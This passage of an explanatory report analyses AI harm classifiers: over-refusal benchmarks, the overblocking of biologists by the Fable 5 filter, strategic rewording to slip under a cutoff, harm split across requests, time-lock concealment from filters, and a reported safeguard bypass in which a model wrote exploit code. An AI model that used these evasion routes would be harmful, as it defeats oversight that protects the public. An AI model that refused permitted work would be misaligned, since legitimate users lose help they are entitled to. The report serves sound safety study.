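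Because of that last condition, some of these prompts resemble the nurse's question, where a cautious partial answer may be better than either refusing or complying fully. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured both how often a model complied and how often it gave a useful reply, which meant either complying fully or helping while avoiding the dangerous part.

| Model | Complied | Gave a useful reply |
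|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.4% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.3% | 74.6% |

GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones in the same family. All 29 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe today's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used to classify the replies, including its own.

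Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B, one on 12,000 general examples and the other on the same examples plus 1,300 from their FalseReject dataset. Adding the FalseReject examples raised the share of useful replies from 57.4% to 98.8% on FalseReject's test set, but only from 44.6% to 64.7% on the hard part of OR-Bench. Part of the improvement is probably specific to the style of FalseReject's prompts.

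A model trained only on general examples of step-by-step reasoning gave useful replies to 97.3% of FalseReject's safe prompts, but it handled only 17.1% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench safely. It did well on the safe prompts mainly because it rarely refused anything. Adding FalseReject examples with reasoning to the training data raised both scores to 100%.

These benchmarks mostly test refusals by the answering model. To test a filter, the operator runs the benchmark prompts through the harm classifier and counts how many score at or above the cutoff, as in the study of Jev.

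### From hard prompts to ordinary traffic

The refusal rate on a benchmark of legitimate requests depends heavily on how its developers chose the prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the same models refused, on average, 12.1% of XSTest's safe prompts, 6.2% of OR-Bench and 40.5% of FalseReject. None of these figures measures how often the models refuse ordinary users.

Building a benchmark only from prompts that some model refused raises the measured refusal rate by design. Suppose five models each refuse 1% of a large set of harmless prompts, independently of each other. A researcher who keeps only the prompts that at least one model refused keeps about 4.9% of the set. That 4.9% includes every prompt a given model refused, so the same model's refusal rate rises from 1% on the original set to 1 / 4.9, or about 20%, on the benchmark.

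An operator can use a filter's refusal rate on a benchmark to estimate its false positive rate on real traffic, if they know how common prompts like the benchmark's are. If one legitimate request in 200 sounds as dangerous as the safe prompts in XSTest, and the filter refuses 12% of these and 0.02% of the rest, its false positive rate is about 0.08%. The estimate depends on the share of legitimate requests that sound dangerous, which differs between a homework helper and a tool for emergency doctors. Benchmarks are more useful for comparing two versions of a filter on the same prompts.

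To measure how often legitimate requests are actually refused, the operator has to score a sample of real requests and have people read the ones above the cutoff. Reading only refused requests shows how many refusals were wrong, but not what share of legitimate users were wrongly refused. The operator also has to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. In Gondil's study, changing that definition changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models' predictions by 15 to 32 percentage points.

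### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a filter that diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Its filters for earlier models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was no longer certain this narrower filtering was enough.

One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. Several models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The model underlying Fable 5 did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This ability could help both gene therapy researchers and someone designing a dangerous virus.

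Anthropic told users that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". Biologists had a much worse experience. An anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that safeguards like these block questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also thought it plausible that a history of interest in biology alone could get every query refused, but offered no test of this.

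The same filter affected independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the filter refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filter intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through.

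On that exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, close to the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored by itself. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much the filter lowered the pass rate. Evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had to search separate log entries to see which model had answered.

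### Five percent of sessions and 0.05% of queries

The "less than 5%" for Fable 5 looks about a hundred times worse than the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's earlier system with a linear probe. But one is a share of sessions and the other a share of queries. A session can contain many queries, and it counts as affected if the filter intervenes even once. If a filter stops a share q of queries independently, the share of sessions with n queries that it affects is:

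1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A filter that stopped 0.05% of queries (q = 0.05%) would affect about 1% of coding sessions with 20 queries and 4.9% of those with 100. The true share of sessions would be lower than the formula gives because flags tend to come in clusters, since someone who asks one question about viruses often asks another.

The 0.05% and 5% figures wouldn't be comparable even if both counted queries. The 0.05% came from a filter aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 5% came from Fable 5's filter, which also covered cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities and most ordinary biology. Anthropic published the 5% on launch day, so its "early data" probably came from testing and early customers, whose requests may have differed from the public's. Both figures include correct stops, so neither is a false refusal rate.

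### Averages and professions

A company could truthfully say that its filter intervenes in "less than 5%" of sessions even if it interrupts most sessions of the people who need the model for biology or security. Suppose biologists and security testers account for 1% of a million sessions, and the filter intervenes in 90% of their sessions but only 2% of everyone else's. That makes 9,000 affected sessions among the professionals and 19,800 among the rest, or about 2.9% of all sessions.

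Measured results from Vals AI show the same effect. The overall score was 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

The share of affected sessions can also fall without any change to the filter if the biologists give up and use another company's model, because their interrupted sessions disappear from the data. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

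### The new biology classifier of August 2026

A US export control order made Fable 5 unavailable for part of June, and the model returned on July 1 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier.

The classifier's developers rewrote its list of permitted and prohibited content, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then generated new training data from the list and retrained the classifier. Retraining can let a question about a blood test through without making a dangerous request more likely to pass, as a higher cutoff would.

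In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no recall figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better ranking rather than from letting more requests through.

It is also unclear what fell by 85%. The August announcement describes a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, says that the classifier fires 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch were elementary questions and 100 were research requests, an 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave 150. An 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would leave 235 (135 elementary and 100 research), an overall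 cut of about 77%. In that second case, a research biologist might notice no difference.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

The September release, Fable 5.1, came with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in one passage and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code in another, although interventions also include correct stops. It attributes part of the change to a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, so that part comes from a policy that prohibits less rather than from a more accurate classifier.

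The 60% reduction is measured against Fable 5's previous safeguards. Those included the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic had retrained after a reported bypass, and the retrained version flagged more harmless coding requests. Some of the reduction may only have undone that increase.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two areas, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% is 55%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

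In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff warns readers not to treat the 55% reduction in false positives as the chance that their own request will get through. He mentions an independent test in which Fable 5.2's filter diverted a defensive request for a plan to make an application more secure.

As of late November 2026, most Claude applications send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Flagged biology requests now get better answers than they did in June, when Opus 4.8 handled them too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5 itself has no fallback model for biology because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

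On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. Anthropic gave a standard error of about 4 percentage points for earlier models on this test, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Even with a small average gap, the loss could still be large for biologists, whose work still triggers the filter. Help Net Security describes Fable 5.2 as blocking most biology research tasks.

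### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The new classifier arrived about two months after launch, which fits that estimate.

Compared with a delay, the broad filter did biologists little harm, because they would have had no Fable 5 in either case and could still use Opus 4.8. Programmers and analysts got the new model two months earlier. The people with the best complaint paid for Fable 5 expecting it to answer ordinary questions, then found that it passed those questions to a cheaper model. Anthropic had at least announced this, unlike its hidden safeguard against AI research.

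The anonymous biologist who wrote the guest post disputes that the model was so dangerous in biology. The biologist argues that Anthropic makes strong public claims about biological risk but shows little public evidence of biological competence, and that such claims could lead governments to impose harsh rules on useful research. Outsiders had trouble checking these risk claims in June because the filter refused nearly all biology questions that independent testers asked.

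Anthropic has since reported results from two outside organisations that tested proteins designed by Mythos 5.1. Nearly half of the proteins bound to their targets, compared with 10% to 15% for typical designs today. This supports the claim that the models are good at biology, but it is much weaker evidence that they would help someone make a weapon, which requires many other skills and materials.

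The argument from delay also weakens with time. It explains why Anthropic launched in June with a filter that couldn't tell a school question from weapons research, but not why professional biologists without special access still got answers from a weaker model in November. The case for restricting them depends on the danger of missing a harmful request and on how quickly Anthropic can verify who they are.

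## Harmful requests that score below the cutoff

A classifier can misjudge a harmful request that the sender wrote naturally, without thinking about the filter. A sender can also evade the filter deliberately, by rewording a request until it scores below the cutoff.

Ordinary misses have much the same causes as false refusals. For example, a classifier may give a request a low score because it uses a slang name for a drug, and that name never appeared in the training data. New training examples can fix that, but they can't help with a poisoner who sends exactly the same question as a nurse.

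An operator can estimate the rate of ordinary misses by scoring a sample of harmful requests. If the filter catches 95% of them this month, it will probably catch about 95% next month, as long as people keep sending similar requests. But people trying to evade the filter change their requests in response to it. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) expect a classifier that does well on their test set to catch unintentional policy violations, but they say the results are no evidence of how robust it is to an intentional adversary.

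### Why a fixed cutoff invites rewording

With a cutoff of 0.5, a request that scores 0.51 is refused and one that scores 0.49 gets a full answer. Lowering a score from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't help the sender, because the request is still refused. People whose requests score just above the cutoff therefore have the most to gain from a small change.

Each response also shows the sender whether the request scored above or below the cutoff. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because different wordings of one request tend to get similar scores. This lowers the chance of success, but a sender who learns from the refusals can raise it again. A filter that scores each request separately doesn't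 become stricter after repeated attempts.

### A model of strategic rewording

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his input before Jury classifies it, but every change takes money or effort. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original inputs, and Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much of either. One example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads.

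For a harm-score filter, suppose that getting an answer is worth 1 to the sender and that lowering the score costs 5 per unit. (Hardt and colleagues make acceptance worth 2, but Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use 1.) A sender whose request scores s, at or above the cutoff t, will reword it if

5 · (s − t) < 1

People whose requests score less than 0.2 above the cutoff will reword them and get through. If the cutoff is 0.5, this lets through requests that originally scored up to 0.7. To stop every request that originally scores 0.5 or more, the designer has to set the cutoff at 0.3.

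| Original score | Cost of getting below 0.5 | Result with a cutoff of 0.5 | Cost of getting below 0.3 | Result with a cutoff of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | Answered | 0 | Answered |
| 0.40 | 0 | Answered | 0.50 | Answered after rewording |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | Answered after rewording | 1.25 | Refused |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | Answered after rewording | 1.60 | Refused |
| 0.95 | 2.25 | Refused | 3.25 | Refused |

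With a cutoff of 0.3, the filter ends up answering exactly the people the designer wanted it to answer. But honest users whose original requests score between 0.3 and 0.5 have to reword them. If their scores are evenly distributed across that range, they lose 0.5 on average by doing so, half the value of the answer. Those who don't know how to reword a request, or don't realise that it would help, are refused.

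Milli and colleagues call the average cost to people who deserve acceptance the "social burden". They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a decision-maker who gains accuracy by guarding against strategic behaviour always increases this burden. They recommend weighing accuracy against the burden, which usually leads to a cutoff between the one that ignores rewording (0.5 in the example) and the one that fully compensates for it (0.3).

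The lower cutoff also depends on how much senders want the answer. If d is the original score at which the designer wants to start refusing, v is the value of an answer and c is the cost per unit, the cutoff has to be

t = d − v / c

With d at 0.5 and c at 5, deterring somewho values the answer at 2 requires a cutoff of 0.1, and deterring someone who values it at 2.5 requires a cutoff of 0, which refuses everything. A lower cutoff can therefore deter people who are mildly interested in a harmful answer, but to stop people who want it badly, the designer has to make rewording harder.

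Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer loses little by changing some features of a post, such as its length, but may lose all earnings from it by removing a web address. Their classifier took these losses into account. In simulated games, it was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers changed their posts only slightly, and even when the assumed losses were partly wrong.

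Someone sending a harmful request can usually reword it easily, but can't easily change what information they need in the reply. This is a good reason to score replies as well as requests.

Finding the best classifier can be very hard, though. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that works when each input is assigned a number and the cost of changing one input into another is the difference between their numbers. For general cost functions, they prove under a standard assumption that even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding classifiers that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them.

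### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that senders know the classifier, and therefore their scores. Most people who use a chat assistant see only whether they got an answer. Some will give up when a small change to their request would have worked, and others will change far more than they need to. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often work out how it behaves from its decisions. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who shared advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Because such knowledge spreads gradually, Milli and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could also tighten the cutoff gradually.

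The example also assumes that rewording takes everyone the same effort. If lowering the score by one unit took an expert 2 units of effort and a beginner 10, the expert would reword requests that score up to 0.5 above the cutoff, and the beginner only those up to 0.1 above it. A margin of 0.2 would then be too narrow to stop the expert and wider than necessary for the beginner.

Differences in how much effort rewording takes affect honest users too. If the cutoff is 0.3 and a harmless request scores 0.45, the user must lower the score by 0.15. At 5 units of effort per unit of score, this takes 0.75, and the user rewords the request and gets an answer. Someone writing in a second language might need 10 per unit, or 1.5 in total, and gives up. Milli and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same scores but one needs more effort for each change, a stricter cutoff never narrows the gap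 in burden between them and usually widens it.

The gap can also widen when raising a score is equally hard for two groups but one group has lower scores. In a sample of about 300,000 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A stricter cutoff for loans would therefore burden those Black borrowers more. Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to raise a credit score rather than measuring it, so the data supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

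Finally, rewording a request sometimes reduces the harm as well as changing the score, contrary to the model's assumption. If a sender removes the dangerous detail from a request and gets a general answer, the filter has worked as intended. Disguising a request also takes effort and can make the answer worse. Anthropic measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where some methods of bypassing its classifiers cut the language model's accuracy from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied by method, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the language model's ability.

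### Harm spread over several requests

Suppose a harmful project needs five pieces of information, and thousands of people ask for each of them for ordinary reasons. A well-calibrated classifier might give each request a score of 0.01, because only about 1 in 100 people who send it mean harm. But very few people ask for all five, and a much larger share of them may be planning the project. A filter that scores each request separately can't take the combination into account. Lowering the cutoff to 0.01 would block the project's requests, but also those of thousands of legitimate users.

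A classifier that reads the whole conversation can consider the requests together. Pramod and colleagues tested this with AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. They used 582 harmful goals that earlier researchers had each divided into three to thirteen harmless-looking steps, and 583 harmless series of steps. A language model acted as the agent and simulated the results from its tools. Classifiers then rated the conversations for suspicion from 1 to 10, with a cutoff that flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones.

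| What the classifier read and judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| The whole conversation, judging the intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% |

The last column counts flags raised after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it carried out the overall goal. Most other flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An operator might welcome an early warning when a conversation does turn out to be harmful, but the classifiers also flagged conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. In a separate test of such conversations, the classifiers that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of them with most of the models tested.

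A single language model wrote all the conversations, so real conversations may be harder or easier to classify. The 10% false positive limit is also a hundred times the 0.1% that Anthropic has used as a target, and recall at 0.1% would probably be much lower.

Reading more text doesn't help if the classifier scores the wrong thing. Pramod and colleagues also tested prompt injection, where the harmful instruction reaches the agent through a source such as an email. The classifier that scored the intent behind the tasks could barely separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, while the one that scored the agent's actions read the same text and separated them almost perfectly.

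Even a good conversation-level classifier can't detect harm that someone spreads over several conversations, accounts or companies.

### What the theory rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an efficient filter outside the model can't always tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For any large and varied source of harmless requests, there are a language model and a source of harmful requests for which no sufficiently fast filter can tell the two kinds of request apart. Such a filter has to let the harmful requests through or refuse harmless ones too.

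The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which use cryptography to lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. Locking the message is quick, and using more computers in parallel doesn't open it much sooner. If a harmful request is locked inside harmless-looking text, a model with enough computing time can open it, but a filter that runs for less time can't.

This assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the speed difference realistic, because an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter to answer requests. They also prove versions that defeat slower filters, but in these the model cooperates with the malicious sender.

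Ball and colleagues' result for filters that read replies is stronger in one respect, since it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it concerns a special kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can check. They acknowledge that filtering replies is easy when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is more relevant to a business plan with subtle discriminatory effects than to a recipe for a known poison.

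These results have limited practical reach for present-day filters. They show only that some models defeat every fast filter, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. A company that trains its own model has no reason to build one that looks for locked messages in ordinary text. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often real attackers succeed. A filter that stops most of them can still be worth running, even though no one can prove that it stops them all.

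Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in software on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed artificial until someone used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. They conclude that filters that lack access to the model's internals can't ensure safety on their own.

Linear probes have some of that access because they read the answering model's activations. They also benefit from the model's own computation, so the main proof doesn't directly apply to them. But in Karne's tests they still missed most of the indirectly worded requests that the model answered. When a cascade starts with a small text classifier, the theorem's conditions fit that stage best because it has to be fast.

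### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

On Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it and on the less restricted Mythos 5. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

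The government acted on national security grounds, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's statement in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was responding to the report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

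*How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* (Financial Express) cites reports from other news outlets that suggest further reasons for the crackdown. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said the White House had never raised it with the company.

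Accounts of the negotiations differ as well. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier warning of a national security threat.

Anthropic argues that the bypass let through only requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked on purpose. It sorts bypasses into three types by what they unlock.

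| Type of bypass | What the sender gets | Anthropic's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Behaviour in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour | Very unlikely to be harmful |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Usually low to moderate |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Most concerning |

Anthropic classed the Amazon bypass as minor. Every other model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, said no bypass had taken place. According to Techzine's report on the export ban, she says she is the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report and argues that it describes standard defensive work. More than a hundred security leaders joined her in asking the government to reverse the order.

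This evidence suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards failed only within their safety margin. Anthropic's explanation lists finding vulnerabilities as an ambiguous request, which its classifiers should block, and places the safety margin below such requests. By this description, the bypass went at least partly beyond the margin. Anthropic's definition of "minor" is broad enough to cover this, but a government reading the same report could reasonably have been more worried.

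The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the retrained classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags routine coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier stops unreported methods.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would score low on added capability. It would probably score higher on ease of use, since Techzine describes it as surprisingly simple. A shared scale might have helped Anthropic and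 the government discuss such differences, though they could still have disagreed about how much each score should count.

### Defences and their costs

Lowering the cutoff creates a wider margin, so a small reduction in score no longer gets a harmful request through. As in the strategic model, this harms honest users, but answering flagged requests with a weaker model can reduce the harm. If the stronger model's answer is worth 1 to an honest user and the weaker model's is worth 0.8, a flagged user loses 0.2 instead of 1. A malicious sender who needs the stronger model gets little from the weaker one, so he still has almost as much reason to evade the filter as he would if flagged requests were refused.

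Scoring whole conversations catches harm that isn't apparent from any single request, but it takes more computing. In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, a classifier that rereads everything after each new message reads 210 messages instead of 20. Storing earlier computations avoids much of this extra work. A harder problem is that one suspicious message can keep affecting the score long after the user has changed the subject, which may cause false refusals of later requests.

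An operator can also watch for accounts whose requests repeatedly score just above or below the cutoff. Someone who keeps rewording a request to get past the filter will probably produce many such scores. Some innocent users, such as toxicologists, probably will too, so the pattern is a better reason to have a person review an account than to close it. Someone evading the filter can also avoid a clear pattern by spreading requests across several accounts.

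Monitoring accounts requires the company to keep their data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study and stop bypasses. In the statement that IT-Online reprinted, Anthropic says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

A company can retrain a classifier on examples of a bypass only after learning of it. To learn of bypasses sooner, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The improved classifier for Fable 5 took about two weeks. A developer in a hurry can easily overcorrect, because harmless requests that resemble the bypass may take longer to collect than examples of the bypass itself.

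Explaining less about why the filter stopped a request gives an evader less help. Showing the score would help an evader most, because it would reveal whether each new wording had moved closer to the cutoff. Naming the policy area reveals less, and a refusal with no explanation reveals the least. But honest users need explanations. If the nurse learned that the filter had flagged her question for self-harm, she could add that a patient had just swallowed a packet of painkillers. Without an explanation, she might not know what to add, while an evader could still learn from the refusal that the request had scored too high.
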